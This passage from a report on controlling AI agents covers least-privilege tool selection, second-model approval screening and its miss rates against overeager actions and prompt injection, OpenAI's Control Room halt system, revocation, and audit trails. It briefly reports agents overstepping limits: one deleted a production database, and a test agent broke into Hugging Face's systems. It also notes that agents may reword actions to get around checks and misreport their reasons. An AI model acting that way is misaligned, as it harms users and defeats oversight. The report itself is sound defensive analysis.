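All these systems leave the agent some choice within their limits, so it may still pick a more powerful tool than it needs. Parkinson and colleagues expect visible prices to encourage restraint. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested part of that idea in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They used ToolPrivBench, where every task can be done with a narrow tool if the agent tries again after an error. They added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer,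 cost 9/10", and also tried an instruction to use the fewest permissions and retry at the same level after a failure. Agents could ignore both the labels and the instruction.

The labels made most models slower to reach for a broad tool. Qwen3.5-397B, for instance, used one before trying all the narrow ones in 38.4 per cent of scenarios without labels and 19.1 per cent with them. But it often tried each narrow tool once, got an error each time, and then used the broad tool anyway. The share of tasks that models finished without ever using a broad tool is therefore a better measure:

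| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.4% | 5.0% | 11.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.8% | 14.0% | 24.4% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1% | 41.4% | 63.4% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
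| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

The instruction helped more than the labels on every model, probably because it told the models to retry. Claude's figures are low because it usually tried each narrow tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, not because it used broad tools. Llama got worse because it often called tools that did not exist, and any added text made it do so more often.

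Labels in the same format that gave each tool's response time did not reduce any model's early use of broad tools, so the effect comes from the information about privilege. The privilege labels also kept most of their effect when 30 per cent of them were wrong. MCP already lets servers attach hints about what a tool does, and these could carry such labels. But a malicious server could describe a dangerous tool as harmless, so a company would have to write the labels itself or check them.

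Developers can go beyond prompting and train a model further to choose narrow tools. Yang and colleagues first showed small models examples of good choices, then let them practise and rewarded them for completing tasks with narrow tools. The rate of over-privileged choices for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9 to 27.0 per cent, and a 4-billion-parameter model that reasons before it acts reached 18.9 per cent. The models kept between 96 and 100 per cent of their scores on general tests. The training and test scenarios were different but built in the same way, so the gain may be smaller on a company's own tools. Even after training, Qwen3-8B made an over-privileged choice in more than a quarter of cases, which is too often to rely on training without enforcing access limits.

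### Vague requests and wrong refusals

A limit can fit a task only if someone knows what the task is. "Tidy up the duplicate tickets" doesn't specify which tickets count as duplicates or whether tidying includes deleting. A system that derives permissions from the request must infer the missing details or prompt the user for them. If it infers them, permissions that are too broad may let the agent delete tickets the user wanted to keep, and permissions that are too narrow block work the user asked for.

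When a request is ambiguous, PAuth prompts the user, which is safe but interrupts them. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem, because OAuth gives an agent too much access even when the request is clear. That is true, but companies still have to deal with ambiguity because their staff will keep writing vague requests. Progent prompts the user only before adding permissions, so nobody is asked about excess permissions in the initial policy.

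Whether a gate wrongly refuses depends on its settings as well as on the request. Iyer and Babu's gate penalises risk when choosing between a short route that uses a risky tool and a longer, authorised one. The gate made agents fail half the tasks that needed a risky tool when the penalty was 0.5, but caused no failures when it was 2. A company would have to find the right setting for its own tools, and would learn about a wrong one mainly from complaints. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* warns that mistakes in such policies can break an agent's work or create new weaknesses.

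Refusals that follow the rules can still block work a developer wants done. For example, a developer may want an agent to read comments from the public and then move a piece of private code into a public repository. Elastic least privilege would refuse this because it combines all three forbidden properties. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that the owner approve a single exception, or that a trusted step clean the material before a separate session publishes it. Starting a new session is not enough if that session reads the same comments and private code.

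The tests measure refusals over only a few hundred tasks. If Progent's 3.1-percentage-point shortfall in Luo and colleagues' comparison held at a company that gives its agents 1,000 tasks a day, about 31 more tasks would fail each day, which would give staff a reason to ask for the old, broad token back.

### Harm from permitted calls

An agent can do damage through a series of calls that each follow the rules. Suppose a support agent may refund up to £200 without approval. A check that looks at each call separately would let it issue 500 refunds of £190, a total of £95,000. To prevent this, the check has to track earlier calls and limit the total per day or per customer. Banks do this for card payments, and a company can do it for refunds because refund amounts can be added together.

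Other kinds of harm are harder to add up. An agent may look up one customer's address at a time until it has copied the whole customer list, or read a private file in the morning and leak its contents in an innocent-looking message in the afternoon. Surapani and colleagues identify limiting this accumulated access as one of the two main unsolved problems in agent authorisation. The other is enforcing authorisation at the moment of each call.

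PAuth avoids part of the problem because it would allow 500 refunds only if the request called for that many. Hiding tools helps when a task needs only one of two tools that are dangerous together. However, Iyer and Babu concede that their risk labels, which apply to single tools, don't capture tools that are dangerous only in combination.

Elastic least privilege deals most directly with combinations of permissions. The amount it deducts from an agent's budget depends on everything the agent holds and has held in the session, so assembling a dangerous combination in small steps uses at least as much of the budget as requesting it all at once. But the budget measures permissions held over time, not what the agent does with them, so the support agent could still issue its 500 refunds within a single 20-minute lease. Parkinson and colleagues cite another proposal, the Irreversibility Budget,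 which would suit refunds better because it makes a deduction for each effect.

None of these limits covers combinations spread over several agents with separate owners. Parisel's theory is meant to flag such combinations in advance, so that a company can add checks or approvals where the agents' permissions meet. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of 35 developers of agent products, found that some already do something similar within one agent by restricting which tools can be used together, so that sensitive data does not flow into the wrong service.

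### Is ordinary access management enough?

Much of the harm in the public incidents came from ignoring old advice. Drift's chatbot, for example, had excess permissions. Surapani and colleagues say that none of the individual principles behind their requirements is new. Least privilege is also standard in the security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and it applies to programs that act for users as well as to people. On this view, a company should treat an agent like any other account by giving it a role, keeping its tokens short-lived, and reviewing both.

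Sharma and colleagues' case against OAuth scopes is the main reply to this view. Parkinson and colleagues take a middle position. They accept that existing systems can enforce changing permissions, but argue that the agent lacks a way to compare the access each of its options would require.

Each side seems right about a different kind of agent. An ordinary role suits a pipeline that does the same job every night, but not a general assistant. Progent and PAuth are useful for the assistant, but even they rely on ordinary access management, because checking an agent's calls precisely doesn't help if the agent can find an administrator's key in a file.

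Standards still mostly reflect the older view. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth, had at least four drafts on agent identity in early 2026, according to Prakash, who is promoting a rival protocol. One combines existing standards into a general model, but its section on authorisation contained only the placeholder "TODO Security". Another ties an agent's identity to its owner's, a third adds details about the agent to a token, and a fourth covers creating and removing agents' accounts. A separate draft passes the original user's identity between services within one organisation, without reducing the permissions. All these drafts could still change or lapse. MCP has adopted OAuth's rules for logging in to a server and lets a company's identity provider broker access, but authorisation remains optional, and the protocol has no equivalent of PAuth's check against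 the user's request.

A company can also change the agent to suit the access controls. One developer in *The Perils of Agency* had replaced an agent that planned its own work with a "predefined workflow", in which the steps, and so the permissions, are known in advance. This gives up some of the flexibility people want from an agent, but it needs no new standard. Only 9 of the 35 developers described controlling which data their agents could reach and which tools they could call. The sample is small, and others may have had controls they did not mention, but the next improvement for many products is probably to add ordinary controls like these.

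## Can people approve, stop or undo a model's actions in time?

An agent can do damage even if it has only the permissions its task requires. An agent assigned to delete old storage volumes, for example, may delete the wrong one. Besides limiting permissions, companies therefore rely on people to approve actions beforehand, stop an agent partway, or repair the damage.

### What a 93 per cent approval rate means

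In its original default mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93 per cent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the rate at 97 per cent.

An approval rate doesn't show whether people are paying attention, because it also depends on what the agent asks for. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous and 20 are harmless but unwanted. A user who reads every request refuses those 30 and approves 97 per cent. A user who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97 per cent, but will most likely approve all 10 dangerous ones.

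Anthropic tested whether people pay attention to permission prompts in a study of 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Anthropic's automated screening blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The testers and the screening together would have stopped 943, six more than the screening alone.

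The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so a developer whose live database is at stake may read the prompts more carefully. Anthropic also used the results to justify making the screening its default. Still, testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, a drop consistent with fatigue.

Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have either used the mode that skips approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off.

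### Fewer questions and a second model

A company can ask people to approve only consequential actions. OpenAI does this with its coding agent, Codex, which carries out low-risk actions freely inside a sandbox but stops for review before riskier ones. People also seem to think harder when they are asked to approve something larger. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the whole plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Users may reject some plans because they prefer another approach, rather than because they are worried about safety.

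In Anthropic's auto mode, a second model makes most of the approval decisions. The agent can read files and edit those in its project without a check, and the second model screens nearly everything else. The second model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. This keeps the agent's justifications, and any text injected into that material, out of the decision.

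The screening has a quick first pass that errs toward blocking and a slower second pass that reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls, the second pass reduced the share wrongly blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent. But it also raised the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent. In these actions, the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised.

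*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's equivalent, in which a separate agent reviews actions that cross the sandbox's boundary. The last two rows below are calculated from its detection rates, as quoted in *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026).

| System | Dangerous actions tested | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
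| Anthropic's auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Anthropic's auto mode | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Anthropic's auto mode | 1,053 commands from the tester study | 11% |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | Overeager actions | 9.7% |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | Prompt injections | 0.7% |

The tests differ too much to rank the two systems. The 17 per cent is about 9 of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the second model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might take a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

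Risky actions are harder to catch when requests are vague. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with deliberately ambiguous requests, in which auto mode missed far more risky actions than in Anthropic's own tests. Many of these went through as file edits, which the second model doesn't check. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

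Screening also performed less well against injections in a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent with Auto-review, so Auto-review prevented about seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but the average success rate without screening was only 0.09 per cent, so this result provides little evidence of how well the screening works.

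A second model that reviews steps one at a time can also approve a series of steps that is harmful only in combination. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that addresses this by following the whole session, which it can pause to alert the user.

After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode stops the agent and prompts a person to decide what to do. In a pipeline there may be no user to alert, and if the agent is running unattended, the program ends.

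### What revocation has to cover

Closing an agent's program stops its loop but leaves its credentials working. Suppose an engineer discovers at 5 a.m. that the refund pipeline has misread the night's tickets. To stop it completely, the engineer has to deal with four things:

- **Access tokens.** Some services check only a token's signature and expiry date. They will accept a revoked token until it expires, which may take an hour.
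- **Refresh tokens.** If the engineer cancels only the access token, the program can exchange the refresh token for a new one.
- **Copies held by vendors.** A vendor's copy works until the service that issued it revokes it, and so does any copy stolen from the vendor. Closing the account with the vendor may not be enough.
- **Queued jobs.** The mistaken refunds are already in the warehouse table. At 6 a.m. the payment program will read them and pay them with its own bank credential, even if the engineer has revoked every credential the model's program uses.

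The engineer therefore needs a list of the model's credentials and the systems that act on its output. The credentials may come from several issuers. For instance, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens, but Google had to revoke the email tokens separately.

### Nine seconds to delete, 35 to halt

Cursor's agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to read an alert and respond. PocketOS then waited 30 hours for a clear answer about recovery.

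An automatic halt can be much faster than a person. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works:

1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
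2. When the job next requests output from its model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds happens because the software keeps a temporary copy of earlier permissions. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers. These include all of OpenAI's research jobs on frontier models, but not the services OpenAI sells to customers, which have separate emergency controls.

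The 35 seconds start only when a person or monitoring system decides to stop the job. Even if that decision is immediate, a nine-second deletion can finish before the halt takes effect. An alert also doesn't guarantee a stop. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) mentions an alert at OpenAI that failed to produce the expected halt. Close monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20 per cent of the amount used to run the monitored models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

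Stopping a model's output prevents the agent from requesting more tool calls, but outside services will still finish the calls they have already accepted, such as delivering an email, completing a deletion or running a scheduled job. Any credential the agent has copied elsewhere will also keep working. Stopping the model can also leave work half done, such as a refund that the bank has paid but the ticket system still lists as due. If another agent picks up that ticket, it may pay the customer twice.

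OpenAI's customers have a separate monitoring system with similar limits. *Misalignment monitoring*, an OpenAI guide for developers, warns that an action may finish before the monitor identifies a problem, and that stopping a conversation doesn't undo earlier actions. Even when an alert shows that OpenAI has registered a block, the developer has to check that the work stopped. For some kinds of request, the system sends alerts but can't stop the conversation, and it doesn't cover OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface.

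### Agents that nobody remembers to stop

Some agents keep their access because people have forgotten about them. In *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that Arrakis Security studied thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. About 76 per cent of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44 per cent had not run in 180 days. Nineteen per cent of agents used keys or tokens that never expired and were written into their settings.

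The 180-day figure is the better measure of neglect, because an agent that prepares a quarterly report can go 60 days without running. One security company's customers may also differ from other companies, and Pogorelec gives no exact number of agents.

A forgotten agent can be dangerous even if nobody steals its key. Outsiders could start about a quarter of the dormant agents through a web address, because the agents didn't verify who sent the request. Tal Baron, chief executive of Arrakis, says that when people stop using an agent, "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it".

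A company can give each agent a named owner and a credential that lapses unless the owner renews it. Under elastic least privilege, temporary permissions would also expire by themselves. But a credential that lapses after 60 idle days would also stop a report that runs only once a quarter.

### Which actions can people undo?

If nobody stops an action in time, the damage depends on whether someone can reverse it.

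| Kind of action | Example | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | An edited customer record, in a system that keeps old versions | Restoring the old version |
| Recoverable at a cost | A deleted database with separate backups | Hours or days of work, and perhaps the loss of recent data |
| Irreversible | A sent email or disclosed customer data | Nothing undoes it, though the company can limit the consequences |

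An action can become harder to undo over time. An employee can correct a customer's credit limit in seconds, but the correction won't recover goods the company has already shipped because of the wrong limit. Whether a company can remedy a leak also depends on the information disclosed, since it can replace a password but not a customer's medical history.

The same request can also fall into a different category at another provider, or at the same provider a month later. On 13 April 2026, 11 days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a storage volume after software sent a deletion request. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Railway kept deleted data for 48 hours only if someone had deleted it through the website.

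### Delayed deletion and separate backups

With delayed deletion, a service hides the data at once but erases it only after a waiting period, during which the customer can cancel. After the PocketOS accident, Railway (2026) extended its 48-hour delay to volume deletions requested by software. According to Abdelwahab, Railway now also delays deleting a volume's backups.

Forty-eight hours to undo a deletion may be too short for a pipeline that runs over the weekend. If an agent deletes a database at 6 p.m. on Friday, the deletion becomes final at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone is back at work. PocketOS's customers noticed on Saturday because they rent out cars at weekends, but an accounting firm might not notice until Monday.

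The delay also covers only the deletion of a whole volume. An agent with a database password can empty the database without deleting the volume. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer whose live database was emptied this way asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received. The reply called the two cases "very different scenarios" because Railway's safeguards applied to the deletion of volumes.

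To undo damage inside a database, a company needs a backup from before the mistake. If the company makes one every midnight and an agent deletes records at 3 p.m., restoring the backup loses 15 hours of work. Railway also offers point-in-time recovery, which keeps a continuous record of changes so a customer can restore the database to any moment the record covers. But restoring the whole database to 2.59 p.m. also removes any correct changes people made after that, and someone has to enter them again.

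Backups help only if the agent can't delete them along with the original. ScyllaDB, which sells a hosted database, used to erase a database cluster's nightly backups whenever a customer deleted the cluster. It now keeps them for one day by default, and for up to 60 days if the customer chooses. But customers can also turn off this retention through the same API that deletes the cluster, so an agent with full access to that API could delete both the cluster and its backups. A cautious company would keep another copy under a separate account that the agent has no credential for.

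### Limits on what nobody can undo

A company can delay some irreversible actions so that there is time to cancel them. If the mail system holds an agent's outgoing messages for ten minutes, a person or a monitor can cancel them before they are sent. A halt must then cover the mail queue as well as the model, or the held messages will still go out.

The Irreversibility Budget, which Parkinson and colleagues cite, instead limits how much lasting loss an agent can cause in a given period. Each action uses some of the budget, depending on the loss that would remain after recovery, so deleting a database with a fresh backup would use less than deleting one without. When the budget runs out, the agent needs an exception to continue. Such a budget works better for limiting refunds than data disclosure, because a single email can disclose the whole customer list.

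For that reason, some actions need to be banned rather than given a budget. Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve sending code or secrets to outside destinations, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. When the work requires irreversible actions, such as paying a supplier, a company can have a person approve each one and keep other approval prompts to a minimum. But even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands, so the company would still need to limit the size of each payment.

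## Can anyone establish afterwards what a model did, and for whom?

Suppose the log of a company's customer-records service contains this entry:

*02:14, integration account, read, 4,000 customer records, succeeded*

The company's AI assistant and a few other programs use the integration account. At least four events could have produced the entry. A scheduled job may have copied the records to the data warehouse, as it does every night. A sales director in another time zone may have asked the assistant which customers had complained about late deliveries. The assistant may have read a support ticket with planted instructions and followed them. Or someone may have stolen the account's token and used it from another computer.

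The entry fits all four events equally well, but they call for different responses. The company doesn't need to do anything about the nightly job or the director's question. If a ticket misled the assistant, someone has to stop the assistant and find the ticket. If a thief has the token, someone has to revoke it.

### Six fields that would separate the events

An audit trail is a set of records from which an authorised person can reconstruct who did what, when and under whose authority. The 02:14 entry would be far more useful in one if the company added six fields:

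1. The person. A name makes the scheduled job unlikely, because the job has no user. It doesn't separate a genuine request from an attack, since a misled assistant is also working for somebody at the time.
2. The task. If the person asked about late deliveries, reading 4,000 records makes sense. If they asked for a summary of one customer's complaints, something went wrong.
3. The agent and its version. This identifies which of the programs that share the account made the call. It also shows whether the large reads began on the day the company changed the model or rewrote the assistant's instructions.
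4. The delegation chain. The assistant may have passed the search to a sub-agent. With every step on record, an investigator can find the one where a single customer became 4,000.
5. The input that prompted the call. A stranger's ticket full of instructions suggests prompt injection. If the model had read only the user's question, it probably made the mistake unaided.
6. The policy decision. This shows which rule allowed the read, or who approved it, and so whether a check failed or nobody had set one up.

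A thief who uses the token from another computer bypasses the assistant's program, so the service would have an entry that matches no task in the company's records. That is good evidence of theft, but the comparison works only if the thief can't fill in the fields. If the service accepts whatever text arrives with the token, the thief can supply the sales director's name.

*SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing agents, puts a similar list into one record:

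*α* = ⟨**P**, planner, executor, tool, auth, *C*⟩

*P* is the chain from the person who made the request to the last agent. The planner is the agent that chose the action, and the executor is the agent that issued the tool call. *Auth* is the authority shared by every member of the chain, and *C* lists the rules the system checked and their results. The record has no field for what the model had read, so it could not by itself reveal a planted ticket.

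### What three logs contain

A single call can leave records in three places. The service keeps its own log. Some companies route their agents' tool calls through a tool gateway, a program that checks and records each call. The program that runs the model can also keep a trace of the agent's work.

| Log | What it usually records | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| The service's log | The account, the operation, the time and the records it opened, including calls by a thief | The task, the material the model read, and the user if several share an account |
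| The tool gateway's log | The tool, its inputs and output, and the policy decision | Calls that go around the gateway, and the events that led to the request |
| The agent's trace | The user's request, the material the model read, and the model's output | Calls made with the same credential outside the agent's program |

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway called Aegis that logs each tool call, including the tool's name, its full inputs and output, the time, and the decision to allow, block or hold the call. The log identifies the agent that made the call, but not the full chain of people and agents behind it.

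Agents' traces often lack basic details. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study in which researchers ran existing traces through an automatic rule-checker. The traces rarely included approvals and never included times. Partly because of these gaps, the checker flagged 29.3 per cent of harmless runs.

To connect the three logs, the program around the model has to attach the same task number to every call, and each log has to keep it. Otherwise investigators must match entries by time, and if the assistant was working for 30 people at 02:14, the time alone doesn't show which of them an action was for. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes labelling every action with the delegation it belongs to. An investigator could then list what the main agent and its sub-agents did for one request, and check whether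 any of those actions led to sharing outside the company.

### The attribution gap

The attribution gap occurs when a service authenticates a call correctly but nobody can tie the call to a task that a person authorised. Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, within the limits of what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three.

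Shared credentials cause much of the difficulty in tracing what a model did and for whom. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6 per cent of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9 per cent treat agents as separate identities. If an MCP server reuses one user's authorisation for other callers, the service may log the wrong person. A separate identity for each agent would show which agent made a call, but not which task it was working on.

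A complete chain still doesn't show that anyone wanted the action. If injected text causes a tool call, *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* attributes the call to whichever delegation was active, because the agent used that delegation's authority. Suppose an account manager had asked for a summary of one ticket, and text injected into the ticket had caused the assistant to read 4,000 records. The chain would lead back to the account manager, and an investigator who relied on it alone would blame someone who did nothing wrong.

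The gap is wider when several organisations are involved. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that the service under attack has a record of the harmful actions, while the company that runs the model has a record of the customer and session behind them. Neither can easily find the other's record. When an agent that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its own test. They identified the source only when they connected their investigations. Human attackers are hard to trace for the same reason, but an agent's model provider may at least have a detailed log that identifies the account.

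*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that organisations sign their own sections of the log and use a shared identity system to join the sections. That could work between companies that have a contract with each other, but it would not help much against an attacker who has no reason to take part.

### How many companies can trace an action?

In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, 28 per cent of organisations said they could reliably trace their agents' actions "to a human or system across all environments". Some of them may be able to trace actions only to another program, so the share that could trace each action to a human sponsor may be lower.

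The online survey of 285 IT and security professionals ran in September and October 2025. Strata Identity, which sells identity software for agents, paid for it and helped write the questions. The 28 per cent represents about 80 respondents. Even if the sample were random, the true figure could be between about 23 and 33 per cent.

The condition "across all environments" is also strict, because a company that can trace every action in its main systems but not in one old database counts among the other 72 per cent. However, *Survey Surfaces Raft of AI Agent Identity Management Challenges* reports from the same survey that only 31 per cent could trace an action back to an agent afterwards, which is easier than finding the person behind it.

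These are people's untested opinions of their own systems. A better survey would give each company one log entry and a day to find out who requested the action.

### When a record cannot settle the question

Nian and colleagues set out what an investigator needs for a defensible verdict:

*V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*)

The action is *s*, and its context is *c*. The finding, *ν*, is whether the agent complied with a stated rule or violated it. The responsible person or component is *r*, and *σ* is the protection against anyone altering the evidence. A record can fail on any one of these five elements even if it is strong on the others.

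For example, an agent might read customer records and send an email. The log might show both actions but omit that a policy check blocked the first email, that the agent reworded it and tried again, and that a person approved the new version. Without a record of those steps, nobody can tell whether the agent sent the email normally or found a way around the check.

Sometimes the logs lack the information needed to decide whether an agent broke a rule. Suppose a company forbids agents to read more than 500 customer records without approval. The 02:14 entry shows 4,000, but if no log has a field for approvals, the company can't tell whether the agent broke the rule. More entries with the same fields wouldn't help. Nian and colleagues prove that, in general, if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant steps recorded, its result is undecidable. They admit that this is not a deep result,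 but a company can apply it before an incident by checking that its logs contain every field its rules depend on.

Keeping such records need not add much delay. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each tool call, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2 per cent).

Nian and colleagues also report 617 security findings in six well-known open-source agent projects, 269 of them critical. Most involved tools that accept a model's input without checking it. These are security weaknesses rather than gaps in the logs, so they are only indirect evidence that the projects would be hard to audit.

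If the logs are missing, investigators can sometimes recover some of what happened from the text that agents produced. A method called implicit execution tracing adds a faint statistical signal to each agent's choice of words, which someone with the right key can detect later. In tests with four to six agents, it assigned between 82 and 87 per cent of tokens (words or parts of words) to the correct agent. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, its accuracy at the level of whole agents was only 21.5 to 24.5 per cent. Rival methods reached 4.2 per cent at most, but even the higher figure is too low to justify blaming a particular agent. The method also works only if the company adds the signals in advance, and it can't show whether an agent followed a rule.

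### What long-running agents lose

An agent that works for hours accumulates more text than its model can take in at once. The program around the model therefore summarises old material, saves notes, reloads them later and gives parts of the work to sub-agents. Shah and Kathrotia argue that many failures happen during these transfers, which ordinary logs of tool calls leave out:

- **Summarising.** In one test they cite, summaries kept an average of only 17 per cent of the user's constraints. If a user says at nine o'clock not to contact customers and the summary drops this, an email at noon looks like any other tool call.
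- **Merging notes.** An agent's saved notes can keep a claim but lose the limits that came with its source. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system, so a stranger's suggestion could later pass for an established instruction.
- **Retrying.** An agent that restarts after a crash may use one approval several times. To prevent this, the program has to count the uses somewhere outside the model's context.
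- **Undoing.** A program can delete a failed attempt from the conversation while the server that runs the model keeps some of its internal calculations. Those leftovers changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases.
- **Delegating.** A sub-agent receives only part of the task. A log of its tool calls doesn't show what the main agent left out or which permissions it passed on.

Shah and Kathrotia built a program that writes a record at every transfer. Each record covers what went in, what came out, where the content came from, and which permissions and approvals were active. They tested it on 240 runs, half of them harmless and half containing one of six kinds of planted fault.

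| Records available | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs wrongly flagged | Faults traced to the exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| A standard trace of the agent's steps | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Transfer records, with checks that use no model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Removing the links between each piece of text and its source caused the largest drop in the share of faults traced to the right step, from 98.3 to 48.3 per cent. Removing the records of approvals and saved states lowered it to 65 per cent.

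The 98.3 per cent is probably much higher than a company would achieve, because Shah and Kathrotia planted the kinds of fault that their records were designed to catch. This choice of faults also partly explains the low figures for ordinary logs. They have not yet tested the system on agents in production. But the comparison shows that a tool log can be accurate in every entry and still omit the cause of a failure.

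The records are quick to write and small. Most took between 12 and 22 microseconds, and they averaged 524 bytes, so a run with 1,000 transfers would produce about half a megabyte. That excludes the full text of what the agent read, which a company has to store separately if it wants to examine it later.

### Are a model's stated reasons evidence?

An agent's own explanation, like the one the PocketOS agent gave for deleting the database, is a poor substitute for a log. Shah and Kathrotia assume that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so in their design the program around the model writes every record and saves it where the agent can't change it.

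An agent's explanation can still help investigators decide where to look. If it mentions a ticket containing instructions to fetch every customer's record, they can check whether the model received that ticket. Reasoning the model wrote before the call deserves more weight than an explanation it gives the next day, because the earlier text was part of the model's input when it produced the call, but that reasoning may also be incomplete.

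A company can get better evidence by running the model again. Suppose investigators restore all the input the model had at 02:14 and repeat the step 20 times with simulated tools, and the model requests the 4,000 records in 18 of the runs. If they then remove the suspicious ticket and the model never requests the records in another 20 runs, the ticket very probably caused the read, whatever explanation the model gave. Anthropic used a similar method when it edited the transcript of one of Claude's attacks.

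This test requires the exact text the model received, not just a summary of the conversation. It also requires the same version of the model, which the provider may have withdrawn by the time anyone investigates.

### Records that nobody can quietly change

An intruder with an administrator's account could delete the 02:14 entry or change 4,000 to 4. To make this detectable, a program can give each entry a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. If *r*ᵢ is the *i*th entry, its hash is

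*h*ᵢ = *H*(*r*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁).

Nian and colleagues rank logs on four levels: no protection, a log that people can only add to, a hash chain, and a hash chain with digital signatures that an outsider can verify. In a hash chain, each hash depends on the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. Aegis reaches the highest level, but Nian and colleagues found only two earlier approaches with any such protection.

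Someone who controls the entire log could rewrite an entry and recalculate the later hashes. Ganesan would prevent this by including the latest hash in each signed request, so that every service the agent uses holds a copy that the company can't alter. An administrator could still switch off recording, but doing so would leave a provable gap. Ganesan therefore calls the design tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof.

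A hash chain also can't reveal an action that never entered the log. Shah and Kathrotia list two problems they have not solved. An attacker may steer an agent to a route that nobody records, or flood the log with so many events that some go missing. Somebody also has to look at the records. Anthropic's first search missed transcripts that the company already had.

### The log holds the sensitive data too

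If the gateway records the full output of every tool call, its log for 02:14 contains a copy of 4,000 customer records. Anyone who can read the log can then read the records, even without access to the customer-records service. A company that gives its assistant a narrow token but lets every engineer search the traces still exposes the records to all of its engineers. The traces would also attract thieves, since they contain material from every system the agents use.

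Logging the person and the task for every call also means staff lose some privacy, because the log is a detailed record of what each employee asked the assistant, including questions about their own pay or health.

Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping only identifiers, labels and hashes in the main log, and putting the full text in an encrypted or restricted store. For short items they recommend a keyed hash, which nobody can calculate without a secret key. With an ordinary hash, someone could recover a phone number by hashing every possible number until one matched.

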